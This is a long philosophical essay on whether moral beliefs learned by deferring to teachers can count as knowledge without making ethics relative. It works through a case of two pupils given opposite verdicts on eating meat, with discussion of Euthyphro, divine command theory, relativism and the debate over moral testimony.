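# Moral Deference and Moral Independence: Can Ethics Be Learned from a Teacher Without Making It Relative?

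## What is the problem with learning ethics from someone else?

Moral deference is the practice of believing that something is right or wrong because another person believes it. Everyone starts out this way, since small children learn from their parents that hitting is wrong long before they could give a reason. Philosophers known as pessimists think something is distinctively wrong with an adult who settles moral questions on another's word, and optimists deny it. An older worry underlies this dispute. People get their first morality from whoever happened to teach them, and teachers teach different things, so it is unclear how anyone could find out that their own teacher was a bad one.

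### Two pupils

Suppose that two pupils, Ada and Ben, each ask their own teacher whether eating meat is wrong. The pupils know the same facts about how farms keep and kill animals, and both know that the animals feel pain and that people in their town could stay healthy without meat. Their teachers know nothing else relevant about farming or nutrition. Ada's teacher, whom she has trusted for years, tells her that eating meat is wrong, while Ben's teacher, whom he has trusted just as long, tells him that it is permissible. Each pupil believes the answer without asking for reasons.

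The example extends a much-used case in which a woman called Eleanor asks a reliable friend the same question and accepts the friend's verdict that eating meat is wrong. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, pointed out that many equally sensible people disagree, and that Eleanor would have formed the opposite belief if she had asked one of them. Ben's case illustrates this other outcome, since he asked someone who disagreed with Eleanor's friend.

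Each teacher gives *moral testimony*, a statement that an act, person or policy is right, wrong, good or bad, offered as something to believe. Each pupil responds with *moral deference*. Matheson (2017), in *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, defines deference as coming to believe a claim merely because one discovers that another person believes it. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, adds that deference depends on what sustains a belief. If Ada later works out for herself why eating meat might be wrong, and believes it for that reason, she has stopped deferring, even though she first believed it on her teacher's word. On Howell's account, a person can also defer without anyone speaking. Someone who lost her moral beliefs through brain damage, found out what she used to think about abortion and adopted that view again would be deferring to her former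 self.

Ada and Ben's deference is *pure* because they already share the relevant non-moral facts with their teachers and take only the moral verdict from them. If Ada had asked her teacher because the teacher had worked in a slaughterhouse, her deference would be partly factual, and hardly anyone objects to that. Moral and factual deference are not always easy to separate. *Against Moral Deference* (Covaci, 2019) discusses words such as "cruel", which both describe and condemn, so a pupil who defers about whether a farming method is cruel may be deferring about both the facts and the moral verdict. Writers also use "pure" differently. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) uses "pure moral testimony" for a verdict that comes without supporting reasons, a condition that Ada and Ben also meet.

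Pure deference varies in how much of a moral judgment the learner leaves to the teacher. Ada may already care about both animal suffering and her family's Sunday roast, and want her teacher only to weigh one against the other. Howell calls this derivative deference, because the answer still comes from her own values. Or she may never have thought that animal suffering mattered, and adopt that value from her teacher. Howell calls this foundational deference and finds it the most troubling kind. A beginner has few values from which to derive answers, so much early moral learning presumably has to be foundational.

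Nothing in the story makes either teacher a *moral expert*, meaning someone much more reliable than most people about moral questions, in general or in one area. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, argues that deference does not require an expert, only a teacher who reliably knows something the pupil does not, as a generous friend may know what generosity calls for. He also observes that children know less about morality than their elders, and that this gap does not suddenly close when they come of age. Adults therefore still face the question of whom to learn from.

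Both pupils lack *moral understanding*, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong that is good enough to explain it and to judge new cases. Hills breaks this down into six abilities. Suppose eating meat is wrong because it causes great suffering for a small pleasure. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can conclude from the suffering that eating meat is wrong and, if told only that it is wrong, give the suffering as the reason. She can also do these last two things in similar cases, such as the force-feeding of geese for their livers. Hills adds that understanding requires truth, so nobody can understand why eating meat is wrong unless it is wrong. At most one of the two pupils, then, could ever come to understand the verdict they now accept.

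*Internalisation* is the process by which a taught standard becomes one the learner endorses, understands and acts on unprompted. Ada has internalised her teacher's standard if, at forty, she turns down goose liver at a table of strangers and can say why without thinking of her teacher. Learners may find it hard to tell whether they have truly internalised a standard, because a pupil with a bad teacher can also come to act on a false standard unprompted and defend it with reasons that seem good to him.

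### Persuasion, advice and obedience

Pupils learn much from teachers without deferring to them. If Ada's teacher had argued the case, and Ada had followed the argument and found it sound, she would believe the conclusion because of the argument. Covaci distinguishes this from deference by asking what the belief depends on. If the teacher later changed her mind without giving a reason, Ada would lose her only support for the belief if she had deferred, but not if she had seen the point of the argument. Someone can also hear the reasons and still defer. In Covaci's example, a friend tells a viewer of a hospital drama that doctors must respect an informed patient's choices even when they think the patient is choosing badly. The viewer does not quite see why, but gives up her own opinion because her friend knows more about medical ethics.

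Advice is harder to classify. Sreenivasan imagines a man whose hard-up cousin needs somewhere to stay. The man's flat is tiny, and he wonders whether generosity requires him to pay for a hotel. His friend Gina, a model of generosity, tells him that a bed at another friend's house would be fine. As critics of deference usually draw the distinction, he defers if he accepts this simply because Gina is reliable about such things, and he takes advice if she helps him see for himself why generosity does not require the hotel.

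Sliwa rejects the distinction between moral advice and moral testimony. She describes a girl who suspects that her friends are bullying a newcomer, knows that she is inclined to excuse them, and asks someone outside the group. If the girl treated the answer as just one consideration among others, her bias could distort her judgment again, so she does better to accept the answer. Sliwa concludes that moral advice is just moral testimony about practical questions. Covaci suspects that the two sides mean different things by "advice", and that seems right. If "advice" means help with one's own thinking, then the girl is deferring, and much of what people call asking for advice is also deference.

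Obedience differs from all of these because it need not involve belief. Ben might eat no meat while staying with an aunt who forbids it in her house, and still think her rule is mistaken. He would be obeying the rule without learning anything from it about right and wrong. Covaci's example of a soldier falls between obedience and ordinary deference. The soldier takes prisoners on her general's orders because she trusts his expertise, but she forms no opinion about whether doing so is right. Covaci and Howell both count acting on trust in this way as a form of deference, though Howell is mainly interested in belief, which is also the source of Ada and Ben's problem.

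### Aristotle's listener and Kant's pastor

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much credit people deserve for listening to good advice. In *The Nicomachean Ethics* (Book I, chapter 4), Aristotle quotes the early Greek poet Hesiod, who ranks the person who knows everything for himself first, the person who listens to good advice second, and the person who does neither last, as useless. Aristotle uses the lines to explain who can benefit from lectures on ethics. Such a student needs good habits from his upbringing. They give him a starting point because he can see *that* certain actions are good without, at first, knowing *why*.

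In this ranking, second place goes only to the listener who "hearkens when men counsel right", so Ada and Ben cannot both earn it. One of them listened just as attentively as the other, but to wrong counsel, and Hesiod gives no hint in these verses of how that pupil could have noticed.

In his 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?*, Kant described most of mankind as living in "nonage", an inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance, and he blamed this on laziness and cowardice. One convenience of such a life, he wrote, was "a pastor who acts as my conscience". He thought the dependence reinforces itself. Guardians warn their charges that walking alone is dangerous, so the charges never try and eventually cannot do it, although they would have learned after a few stumbles.

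*Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Kant*, argues that people who rely on a pastor as their conscience acquire beliefs without appreciating the reasons for them. On this reading, Kant's target is very close to what philosophers now call deference. The chapter concedes that Kant went too far in also listing a physician who prescribes one's diet, because dividing labour with doctors makes sense, but it finds the example of conscience more convincing.

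Kant is closer to Aristotle than his tone suggests. He blames adults who could think for themselves but do not bother, not children, and he allows that a person may postpone his own enlightenment for a while. He does not object to obedience as such, since he says an officer on duty must carry out his orders and may afterwards publish criticisms of them as a scholar. But he accepts relying on someone else's guidance only as a stage, whereas Aristotle considers it a respectable second best. Neither explains, in these passages, how a learner at that stage could tell that the guidance was bad.

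### Four claims that are hard to hold together

The difficulty comes out more sharply as a list of claims, each of them plausible taken singly.

1. Nobody builds a morality from nothing.
2. A learner who only defers cannot detect a bad teacher.
3. Teachers disagree.
4. Of two contradictory teachings, at most one is true.

McGrath (2023), summarising her book *Moral Knowledge*, defends something close to the first claim. People tend to adopt the beliefs of those around them, and by the time anyone can reflect on morality, she has already absorbed moral views from her surroundings. Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, goes further and takes seriously the possibility that testimony is the only foundation for moral beliefs. By contrast, Kornblith, in *Where Does Moral Knowledge Come From?*, thinks that an inborn capacity may be at work when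 diners see at once that it is unfair for the person serving a pie to cut himself a far larger slice than anyone else's. If he is right, pupils have some moral capacity before anyone teaches them. But a sense of fair shares would not help Ada and Ben much with the question about meat.

McGrath also gives the main argument for the second claim. She argues that judging whether someone is reliable about right and wrong typically takes some moral reasoning of one's own, so people tend to credit good judgement to those who already agree with them. Ada finds her teacher wise because the teacher's opinions match her own, but she got those opinions from the teacher. The same is true of Ben and his teacher. Howell replies that a pupil who judges well in one area can test a teacher there and then trust the teacher in another. That may well be so, but such a pupil relies partly on their own moral judgement,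 not just on deference.

The third claim needs little argument. As for the fourth, the same act in the same circumstances cannot be both wrong and permissible, unless each pupil means something different by those words.

The four claims are consistent with one another, but they conflict with the nearly universal belief that a person with an ordinary decent upbringing knows a fair amount about right and wrong. The third and fourth claims imply that at least one of the two pupils has not learned the truth. The second implies that that pupil cannot find this out by deference alone. Because both pupils learned in the same way, the other, if right, seems merely lucky in their teacher. The first claim extends the problem from their beliefs about meat to everything else they have learned.

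One response is to keep deferring and not worry about it. Sliwa describes a woman, Maria, who has no confidence in herself and decides to leave every moral decision to her husband. Sliwa finds this disturbing but doesn't blame moral testimony, since it would be just as disturbing if Maria let him decide what she wore and ate. Whether or not that diagnosis is right, someone who defers completely, as Maria does, has no protection if the other person's judgement is bad.

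Ada might instead hear about Ben, realise she could easily have been in his place, and resolve to hold only moral beliefs she has established for herself. Some caution like this is reasonable on a single disputed question, and Matheson holds that one should suspend judgement where the relevant experts are deeply divided. But as a general policy, such caution leads to helplessness. Philosophers often recommend testing moral opinions by adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together, but McGrath points out that this procedure yields new moral knowledge only for someone who already has a good deal of it. If Ada discards whatever she learned from others, she has almost nothing left to adjust. She also has to eat something this evening, and suspending judgement will not help her choose what.

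The remaining response is to give up the fourth claim, or at least its application to this case. Perhaps eating meat is wrong for Ada and permissible for Ben, because each is right relative to their own teacher, and so their verdicts don't contradict each other. This view is attractive because neither pupil has to be mistaken, and it also makes the second claim harmless, since there is no error to detect. But if a pupil is right whenever she agrees with her teacher, then no teacher can be a bad one, and Ada could not sensibly wonder whether hers had misled her.

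## If right and wrong are learned from a teacher, are they relative to the teacher?

Suppose a friend asks Ada why she thinks eating meat is wrong, and she answers, "Because my teacher says so." Ada may mean that her teacher's word is evidence that eating meat is wrong, as a forecast is evidence of rain. The teacher then has *evidential authority*, and the same things would be right whatever the teacher said. Or Ada may mean that her teacher's word makes eating meat wrong, as a chairman closes a meeting by declaring it closed. The teacher would then have *constitutive authority*, and if the teacher had said eating meat was acceptable, it would have been.

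*Moral relativism* is the view that moral claims are true only relative to a standard, such as a culture's, and that no standard is uniquely correct. Evidential authority doesn't support this view, however many teachers there are. If one forecaster predicts rain tomorrow and another predicts a dry day, one of them is mistaken, and their disagreement doesn't make the weather relative to the forecaster. Similarly, when Ada's and Ben's teachers disagree, one of them is mistaken.

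Constitutive authority does not produce relativism on its own either. If a single teacher's word made acts right or wrong for the whole world, everyone would live under one standard, and Ada and Ben could not both be right by it. *Moral realists* would still object to this arrangement, because they hold that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks of them. Relativism requires several such teachers, each able to make acts right or wrong for their own pupils, and none with a better claim than the others.

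So Ada and Ben can each be right relative to their own teacher only if the constitutive reading is correct. The best-known argument against that reading is about gods.

### The Euthyphro argument

In Plato's *Euthyphro* (English text on Perseus), Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father, who tied up a servant for killing someone and left him to die. Euthyphro tells Socrates that the holy is whatever is dear to the gods. Socrates first replies that the gods quarrel. People settle disputes about number by arithmetic and about weight by weighing, he says, but they become enemies over right and wrong, so the gods presumably quarrel over right and wrong too. The prosecution might then please Zeus and offend Cronus, which would make it both holy and unholy.

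A relativist would accept this result and say that the act is holy for Zeus and unholy for Cronus. Socrates and Euthyphro treat the result as a fault in the definition, which they amend so that the holy is what all the gods love. Socrates then gives a second argument that does not depend on disagreement among the gods.

1. The gods love holy things because those things are holy.
2. A thing is god-loved because the gods love it, just as a thing is carried because someone carries it. The gods do not love it because it is god-loved.
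3. If being holy and being god-loved were the same, either term could replace the other in the first two steps.
4. Making the replacement in the first step gives "the gods love god-loved things because they are god-loved", which the second step rules out. Making it in the second step gives "a thing is holy because the gods love it", which the first step rules out.
5. So being holy and being god-loved are different, and the gods' love does not explain what holiness is.

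Euthyphro accepts the first step without argument, and everything depends on it. The third is also open to question, since swapping two names for the same thing can spoil an explanation. But someone who rejects the first step still has to say why the gods love what they love. If they love an act because it protects the weak, then protecting the weak seems to be what makes it holy. If they have no reason, they might just as well have loved theft. (Psychologists have put a similar question to children, asking whether God could make stealing right.)

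The argument applies even more easily to human teachers. Ada's teacher presumably has a reason for condemning meat, such as the suffering of the animals. If that is a good reason, the suffering makes eating meat wrong whether or not the teacher mentions it. If the teacher has no reason, it is hard to see why Ada should care what she thinks. The teacher must also once have asked herself whether eating meat is wrong. She could not have found out by consulting her own verdict, because she had not reached one yet. If she took the answer from her own teacher, the same problem arises for that teacher.

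### Adams's loving God

The most careful defence of constitutive authority comes from divine command theory, on which God's commands make acts right or wrong. In *Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again*, Adams (1979) compares wrongness to water. People used the word "water" competently for centuries before anyone knew that water is H2O, and he argues that they can likewise use "wrong" competently without knowing what wrongness is. Their concept only specifies the role wrongness must fill. It must be a property that acts have whatever anyone thinks, that belongs to most of the acts people consider wrong, that helps explain why they came to consider them wrong, and that gives a reason to oppose them. Adams thinks that being contrary to the commands of a loving God fills this role best. Because he now offers this as an account of wrongness itself, rather than of what believers mean by the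 word, it also covers the wrongness atheists talk about.

Adams uses the word "loving" to answer the objection that God might have commanded anything. If God commanded cruelty for its own sake, Adams would not call it wrong to disobey, because the command would not come from a loving God.

Adams includes "loving" in the theory because a command to be cruel repels him, and he says that people should rely on their own moral convictions in deciding what wrongness is. This answer therefore concedes that a believer needs some moral judgement that he does not simply take on God's word. Adams seems to accept this. In a later reply to critics, *Responses* (2002), he counts forming one's own ethical beliefs, and disagreeing with others for reasons, as part of ethical competence. In *Divine Commands and the Social Nature of Obligation* (1987), he also limits the theory to right, wrong and duty and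 leaves other ethical qualities to other theories, so presumably God's commands are not what makes love good.

Love may also leave too much undecided. Sullivan (1994), in *Why Adams Needs to Modify His Divine-Command Theory One More Time*, borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's point that love seeks the good of those one loves but gives no guidance when their interests clash. Adams accepts that a loving God could have commanded different principles about euthanasia. Sullivan doesn't mind if the day of worship is arbitrary, but he finds it hard to believe that it is also arbitrary whether a dying patient in great pain may be allowed to die at her own request. One could reply that God is also just and has other reasons for his commands, but then those reasons, rather than the commands, appear to explain why acts are wrong. Sullivan thinks Adams could avoid this problem only if God's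 reasons were so many and varied that the commands gave the better explanation, and he admits that this would need independent support.

Other philosophers would give God's commands a smaller role. The critical chapter *Adams on the nature of obligation* suggests appealing directly to Adams's theory of excellence and leaving out the commands. Audi (2007), in *Divine Command Morality and the Autonomy of Ethics*, keeps a divine command theory but treats the basic moral principles as necessary truths that God's will does not determine.

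Even if Adams is right, his theory does not help the relativist, because it has only one constitutive authority, God. Parents, priests and scriptures can at best provide evidence of what God has commanded, and believers disagree about which sources to trust. Adams mentions the Bible, the teaching office of the Catholic Church, the Quakers' "inner light" and the moral feelings of believers and unbelievers. If Ada's and Ben's teachers both claimed to be passing on God's command about meat, at least one would be reporting it wrongly.

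### Kant on God's commands

Kant mocked people for letting a pastor act as their conscience, which might seem to rule out any submission to a moral authority. Philosophers also commonly read his rejection, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), of theories that derive morality from God's will as a refutation of divine command theory in general. Hare (2000), in *Kant on Recognizing our Duties as God's Commands*, thinks this reading cannot be right, because Kant maintained throughout his life that people should recognise their duties as God's commands.

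Hare argues that Kant's real target was Christian August Crusius, a German philosopher of the previous generation. Crusius believed that people have a "drive of conscience", separate from their wish to help others, which makes them recognise God's law and feel bound by it. Kant replied that people cannot perceive God's perfection directly. If their picture of God's will already includes moral ideas, basing morality on it is circular. Without them, the picture contains only power and vengeance, and obeying such a will would be the opposite of morality.

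Hare reads Kant as saying that nobody wrote the moral law, not even God. God declares the law, binds people to it and enforces it, and a person who makes it her own is willing what God already wills. Hare calls this *autonomous submission*. A person can submit in this way and still do something because a superior has prescribed it, provided that the two share a final end. In Hare's example, a mother wants her teenage son not to sleep with his girlfriend. If the son complies to protect his inheritance, he acts heteronomously, under the rule of something other than his own moral will. He might instead comply out of respect for his mother, or because he accepts her Christian reasons but barely understands them, or because he understands them as well as she does. Hare thinks that sharing an end comes in degrees, and that nobody ever fully shares God's understanding.

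This account plausibly explains how someone could submit and still act as her own person, but it does not carry over easily to human teachers. A fanatic's pupil may also share his teacher's ends wholeheartedly. Hare's believer is safe from taking on bad ends because God is good, not because she is autonomous. Hare says that we cannot judge whether independence from God is desirable without first settling whether there is such a God.

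### Where authority does settle the matter

Hare also finds in the medieval theologian Duns Scotus the view that God could have led human beings to their final good by several routes, and that people's duties to their neighbours bind them because God chose this one. Human authorities often make such choices. Before a country has a rule of the road, there is nothing wrong with driving on the left. Once the law requires people to drive on the right, driving on the left is dangerous, and it is wrong because of the law.

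In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says that some human laws are conclusions from the natural law, as "do not kill" follows from "do no harm", while others are *determinations*, which fill in something the natural law leaves open. For example, the natural law requires that wrongdoers be punished, but a legislator has to fix the penalty. Aquinas compares the legislator to a builder, who has to give the general idea of a house a particular shape.

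Promises and instructions can create duties too. Adams explains this by treating an obligation as a demand that others make within a relationship one has reason to value. Parents and teachers can oblige children by telling them to do something, but he insists that not every demand creates an obligation. It matters whether anyone has actually made the demand, what relationship the person has with those who make it, what they are like, and whether the demand itself is a good one. Hare borrows an example from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in which a student takes a logic course because his department requires it, and so accepts his teachers' right to decide part of what he studies. Similarly, a citizen may vote for a tax because the government needs the money, but once it has passed she should pay because it is the law.

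Ben's aunt has this sort of authority in her own house. By forbidding meat, she may well make it wrong for Ben to eat it there, even if she is mistaken about meat in general. But she has this power only because guests should respect their hosts' reasonable wishes, a duty she did not create. Likewise, the rule of the road binds drivers because they must not endanger one another, a duty no transport minister could repeal. Ada's teacher could ban meat from the school dining room in the same way, but that would not answer Ada's original question, which was whether eating meat is wrong where nobody has forbidden it.

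Such variation is compatible with moral realism. Drivers in London and Paris act rightly on opposite sides of the road, and for the same reason. *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge* (Williamson 2022) adds that a gesture may be offensive in one society and innocent in another. Members of both societies can then know how to behave at home, and go wrong only when they apply their judgement to the other society.

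### What relativists hold

People use "relativism" for several claims. *Descriptive relativism* is only the claim that societies have different moral codes, which almost nobody denies. *Normative relativism* is the claim that people ought not to condemn or interfere with those who live by other codes. This section is about relativism about moral truth, which implies neither tolerance nor interference, because a relativist's own standard might demand either.

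Gilbert Harman defended this view in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975). He thought that saying someone morally ought to do something makes sense only in relation to an implicit agreement among people who intend to act in certain ways provided that others do too. He imagined a contented employee of a murder syndicate who was raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. Outsiders can call the man a monster, but Harman thought it odd to say that he ought not to kill his victim, since he isn't party to the agreement that would give him a reason to refrain. Harman also thought that such agreements explain otherwise puzzling moral beliefs. Most people consider it worse to harm someone than to fail to help, and he would expect roughly this from a bargain between strong and weak, because everyone gains from a ban on harm while the weak gain most from a duty to help.

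David Wong defends a more restrictive relativism in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He argues that morality has functions, above all to make cooperation possible and to help people lead worthwhile lives. Human nature limits the ways of fulfilling these functions, so many possible moralities are inadequate. He believes more than one is adequate, because a society can reasonably give priority either to community and relationships or to individual rights.

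Neither argument relies on the fact that people learn morality from teachers. That fact could not establish relativism, since children also learn multiplication tables from teachers, and how someone acquired a belief is separate from what makes it true. (Some philosophers infer from people's unease about moral deference that there are no moral facts, but that is a different argument.) Neither philosopher makes the individual teacher the standard of right and wrong, either. On both views, the word of Ada's teacher is only evidence of what is right, and she can be a bad teacher. On Harman's view, she could misreport what their community's shared understanding requires, and on Wong's, she could pass on an inadequate morality.

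Relativism would not end the quarrel about dinner, either. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, considers two communities whose words for what one ought to do pick out different properties. Each can speak the truth and even know it, yet they still disagree in action. Clarke-Doane accepts moral realism but uses the example to argue that it cannot settle what to do. The example is just as much a problem for anyone who hopes that relativism will reconcile Ada and Ben. If they are cooking a meal together, they still have to decide what to cook, even if they agree that a dish is wrong for one of them and permissible for the other.

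### If you had been raised elsewhere

Williamson argues that we can have moral knowledge even if a different upbringing would have given us different moral beliefs. Someone raised in a society where everyone accepted slavery and considered its critics crazy would probably have accepted it too. Similarly, someone raised in a society where everyone believed that the earth is flat would probably have believed that, but no one infers that people today do not know that the earth is round. Williamson sees no reason to treat slavery differently. On his view, a possible mistake rules out knowledge only if it is close, meaning that someone in a similar situation, forming beliefs in a similar way, would go wrong. The flat-earth society is too unlike ours for its mistake to rule out our knowledge that the earth is round.

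An obvious objection is that people today rely on genuine experts about the earth, while the flat-earthers do not. Williamson replies that the flat-earth society may have scholarly authorities too, with difficult explanations of why the earth cannot be round. If we may dismiss those authorities because the earth is round, a moral realist may dismiss the slavery-tolerant society because slavery is wrong.

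A critic could object that, as Socrates noticed, moral disputes can't be settled by measurement. Flat-earthers can time an eclipse or sail round the world and find that their maps are wrong, whatever their teachers said, but no instrument measures the wrongness of slavery. This does make moral mistakes harder to correct, though the difference is easy to exaggerate. Defenders of slavery often claimed that the people they enslaved could not run their own lives, and anyone willing to look could have found out that this was false. A good check doesn't guarantee agreement either. Williamson observes that disputes about evolution are no more likely to end than disputes about abortion. The critic's point is also about how people could find out the truth. Many questions about the distant past have no agreed check, yet their answers are not relative to the historian.

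The upbringing argument is awkward for a relativist to use. It is meant to show that learning morals from one's society is unreliable, because someone could have learned a false belief about slavery that way. But if relativism were true, the belief would not have been false relative to the society that held it.

Williamson's reply is convincing about slavery, at least for people raised in societies that have long since rejected it. It is much less convincing about Ada's belief about meat. She could have come to believe that eating meat is permissible without growing up in a distant society, just by having Ben's teacher, who knows the same facts about farming as her own. By Williamson's own test, even if Ada's belief is true, she may have come too close to being wrong to know it on her teacher's word. This gives her a reason to doubt her belief, but not to think that morality is relative,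 because the same would hold of a scientific question on which neighbouring teachers disagreed.

### Anscombe, and the retreat to conscience

Elizabeth Anscombe's lecture "Authority in Morals", which *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* explains at length, discusses how anyone could have a right to be believed about morals if teachers can be wrong. She observes that children need moral teaching, and that those who must teach them have a right to be believed. But a belief is correct simply because it is true, and parents and teachers are fallible. The authority to teach morals therefore seems both necessary and impossible.

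Anscombe first denies that morals are special in this respect. She thinks that even badly taught people "know quite well how to cry out against injustice and lying and treachery", which is a reason to doubt that a bad upbringing does more harm than a bad mathematics teacher. Basic arithmetic and some knowledge of health are indispensable too, and all teachers are fallible, not only moral ones. A mathematics teacher cannot defend a false theorem by pointing to his appointment, and the same must be true of a parent teaching morals. A right to be believed is therefore different from a power to make things true. Anscombe's teachers have evidential authority and a claim on their pupils' trust.

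Anscombe then turns to the view, which she associates with Kant, that people must work out their morality for themselves. She compares conscience with memory. Nobody can judge what happened without relying on his own memory to some extent, but "only a fool thinks that his own memory is the last word". Someone unsure whether he attended a meeting in December does well to check the minutes. Similarly, people need to use their own judgement of right and wrong and also to consult others. She adds that someone who follows orders or advice still has to interpret them and decide to act, so "one can hardly escape being one's own pilot". *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* concludes that deferring is itself an act, which a person can do well or badly and has to answer for.

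Suppose Ada rejects this, blames teachers for the trouble, and resolves to follow only her own conscience. "It is wrong because my conscience says so" has the same two readings as her original answer. If her conscience is evidence, it can mislead her as her teacher could, and she would be unwise to ignore everyone else. If her conscience makes acts right or wrong, she has taken over her teacher's constitutive authority. Everyone else, including Ben, presumably has the same power, so right and wrong would be relative to each individual.

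It also makes moral mistakes harder to explain. A slave-owner with a clear conscience would be doing nothing wrong. Hare raises a similar difficulty for Korsgaard, who holds that obligations come from what people endorse on reflection. Korsgaard grants that a Mafioso who endorses killing is in one sense obliged to kill, though she adds that he has a deeper obligation to give up his role. Without that deeper obligation, the only objection to him would be that other people endorse different things. Similarly, if Ada's conscience approved of eating meat at fifteen and condemns it at forty, she could say that the standard had changed but not that she had discovered a mistake.

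## Can moral knowledge be passed on by someone's word alone?

If a teacher's word is at most evidence of what is right, it matters how good that evidence can be. Suppose Ada's teacher tells her that eating meat is wrong, Ada believes it on the teacher's word alone, and the teacher is right. Ada may then know that eating meat is wrong, just as she knows the date of a battle her teacher told her about, or she may have only a true opinion.

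In some cases, trusting another person's moral judgement seems plainly better than refusing to. Karen Jones's *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999) describes Peter, who has lived in a cooperative house for two years. Any member can veto an applicant, and the women have several times rejected men they considered sexist. Peter firmly opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. He notices blatant examples and sometimes understands a subtler one when somebody explains it, but he cannot apply the lesson to the next case. Because he often fails to see what the women see, he begins to suspect that their vetoes are unjust. He thinks it would be irresponsible simply to trust them, so he moves out. Jones thinks he should have trusted the women's judgement.

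Wiland (1999), reviewing the paper, doubted that Peter would have been taking anyone's word about morality. Peter already believes that treating men and women differently is usually unjustified, so if the women told him only that a candidate did so, he could apply that principle to judge the behavior himself. Karen Jones replied that the principle is too crude. In our society almost all the norms for dealing with other people differ by gender, so Peter would learn very little from hearing only that a candidate treated women differently. He needs the women to pick out which differences are objectionable.

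Wiland also preferred to speak of moral advice, because Peter could have believed the women and still moved out. Jones answered that Peter, given his values, would have stayed if he had believed them, since he left only to avoid taking part in injustice. Like Sliwa, Jones considers advice a kind of testimony, but adds that giving it usually requires knowing the other person well, whereas a stranger can testify that something is unjust.

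Peter's case doesn't settle much about Ada's, because Peter has good reason to distrust his own ability to recognise sexism. Hyun (2017), in *Essays on Moral Realism*, counts deference as pure only if the person deferring doesn't think the other person knows more about the relevant facts and has no reason to think her own judgement is impaired. Few people object to deference when either condition fails. For example, a drunk man who has offended a friend with a joke may sensibly ask the designated driver whether he ought to apologise.

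Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, give an example that meets both conditions. Alonzo interprets John's question uncharitably at a colloquium, and John slaps him. John's only defence is that Stephanie told him slapping was permissible in this situation. She knew nothing about the situation that he didn't, and they were equally clear-headed. Nobody would have found it strange if John had asked her which charity saves the most lives per dollar, or what grade to give a student who had annoyed him all term, but taking her word about the slap does seem strange. Ada's question is more respectable than John's, but she relies on her teacher in the same way that he relies on Stephanie.

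### Two complaints

In 2007, Robert Hopkins distinguished two possible sources of unease about cases like John's. On what he calls the *unavailability* view, moral testimony never makes knowledge available to the hearer. On an *unusability* view it can, but some further norm forbids the hearer to use that knowledge. Similarly, a juror who learns from a reliable newspaper that the defendant has confessed may well know that he did it, but she must not base her verdict on what she read.

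Hopkins rejects five versions of the unavailability view and argues that any other version will fail too. He thinks pessimists do better to say that people should grasp for themselves the moral reasons for their moral views, and that testimony cannot give them this grasp. He leaves open whether even this form of pessimism is correct. Fileva, in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, believes a moderate pessimism is correct but that the main existing defences of it fail, whether they appeal to understanding, feeling, virtue or autonomy.

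If moral knowledge is unavailable through testimony, Ada doesn't know that eating meat is wrong, however good her teacher is. If such knowledge is available but unusable, she may know that eating meat is wrong and still fall short in some other way by relying on that knowledge.

### Is moral testimony different from other testimony?

McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, argues that no such barrier exists. Her *No Difference Thesis* is that moral and non-moral testimony in principle pass on warrant in the same way, where warrant is roughly the support that makes a belief reasonable or turns a true belief into knowledge. Her main argument is that all the major theories of testimony support this thesis. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs independent reasons to trust a speaker, such as a good track record. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may trust a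 speaker unless there are grounds for doubt. Neither condition depends on the subject. If Ada has enough reason to trust her teacher, or no reason to doubt her, she should be able to rely on her teacher's word about eating meat as well as about battles.

An opponent therefore has to find something specific to morality that stops warrant from passing. McShane examines five attempts and rejects them all. Hills also finds the usual attempts weak, and her verdict carries some weight because she is a leading critic of moral deference.

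One proposed explanation for why people refuse to defer on moral questions is that there is no moral knowledge to pass on. Hills replies that testimony might still give people true or better justified moral beliefs. If no moral beliefs were true or better justified than others, it would make sense to stop making moral judgements, yet people who refuse to defer want to make up their own minds.

There is no obvious reason why a person could not learn from someone else that one should be kind rather than patronising. One objection is that moral knowledge is a skill, like swimming, which nobody acquires by being told about it. Hills grants that knowing *how* to be kind without being patronising may be such a skill, but *that* one should be kind rather than patronising is an ordinary claim. A hearer also doesn't need to know the reasons for a moral claim to understand it. Someone can understand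 "that remark was unkind" without knowing what was unkind about it.

A more serious difficulty is that there are no accredited moral experts, and the people who might qualify disagree. Hills points out that a learner only needs someone who is right about the question at hand. She adds that general doubts about moral judgement apply to the learner's own judgement too. This is a fair reply to someone who distrusts all teachers and trusts only herself, but Ada has a more specific problem, which is that Ben had equally good grounds for trusting a teacher who told him the opposite.

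Williamson's test for knowledge raised the same problem, which also arises outside morality because neighbouring science teachers can disagree too. The No Difference Thesis is only the claim that moral testimony works as well as other testimony in similar conditions, so it can be true even if Ada's teacher cannot give her knowledge about meat. If it is true, a child whose parents tell her that stealing is wrong can know that it is, as most people would have said before they heard the philosophical arguments.

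### McGrath's puzzle for realists

If moral testimony passes on knowledge in the ordinary way, it is odd that people feel so differently about relying on it. McGrath made this into a problem for moral realism in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). Nobody minds if Luc asks a geography expert where Tartu is and believes, on her word alone, that it is in Estonia. Many people do mind if John believes on Stephanie's word alone that eating meat is permissible. Hyun sets out the argument roughly like this:

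1. Pure moral deference seems problematic to many people.
2. Certain anti-realist views explain this well.
3. Moral realism does not. If there are moral facts that are neither trivial nor unknowable, some people should know them better than others, and deferring to those people should seem as normal as deferring to a weather forecaster.
4. If one theory explains a significant fact and its rival does not, that fact counts significantly in favour of the theory that explains it.
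5. So people's unease about moral deference counts significantly in favour of those anti-realist views over moral realism.

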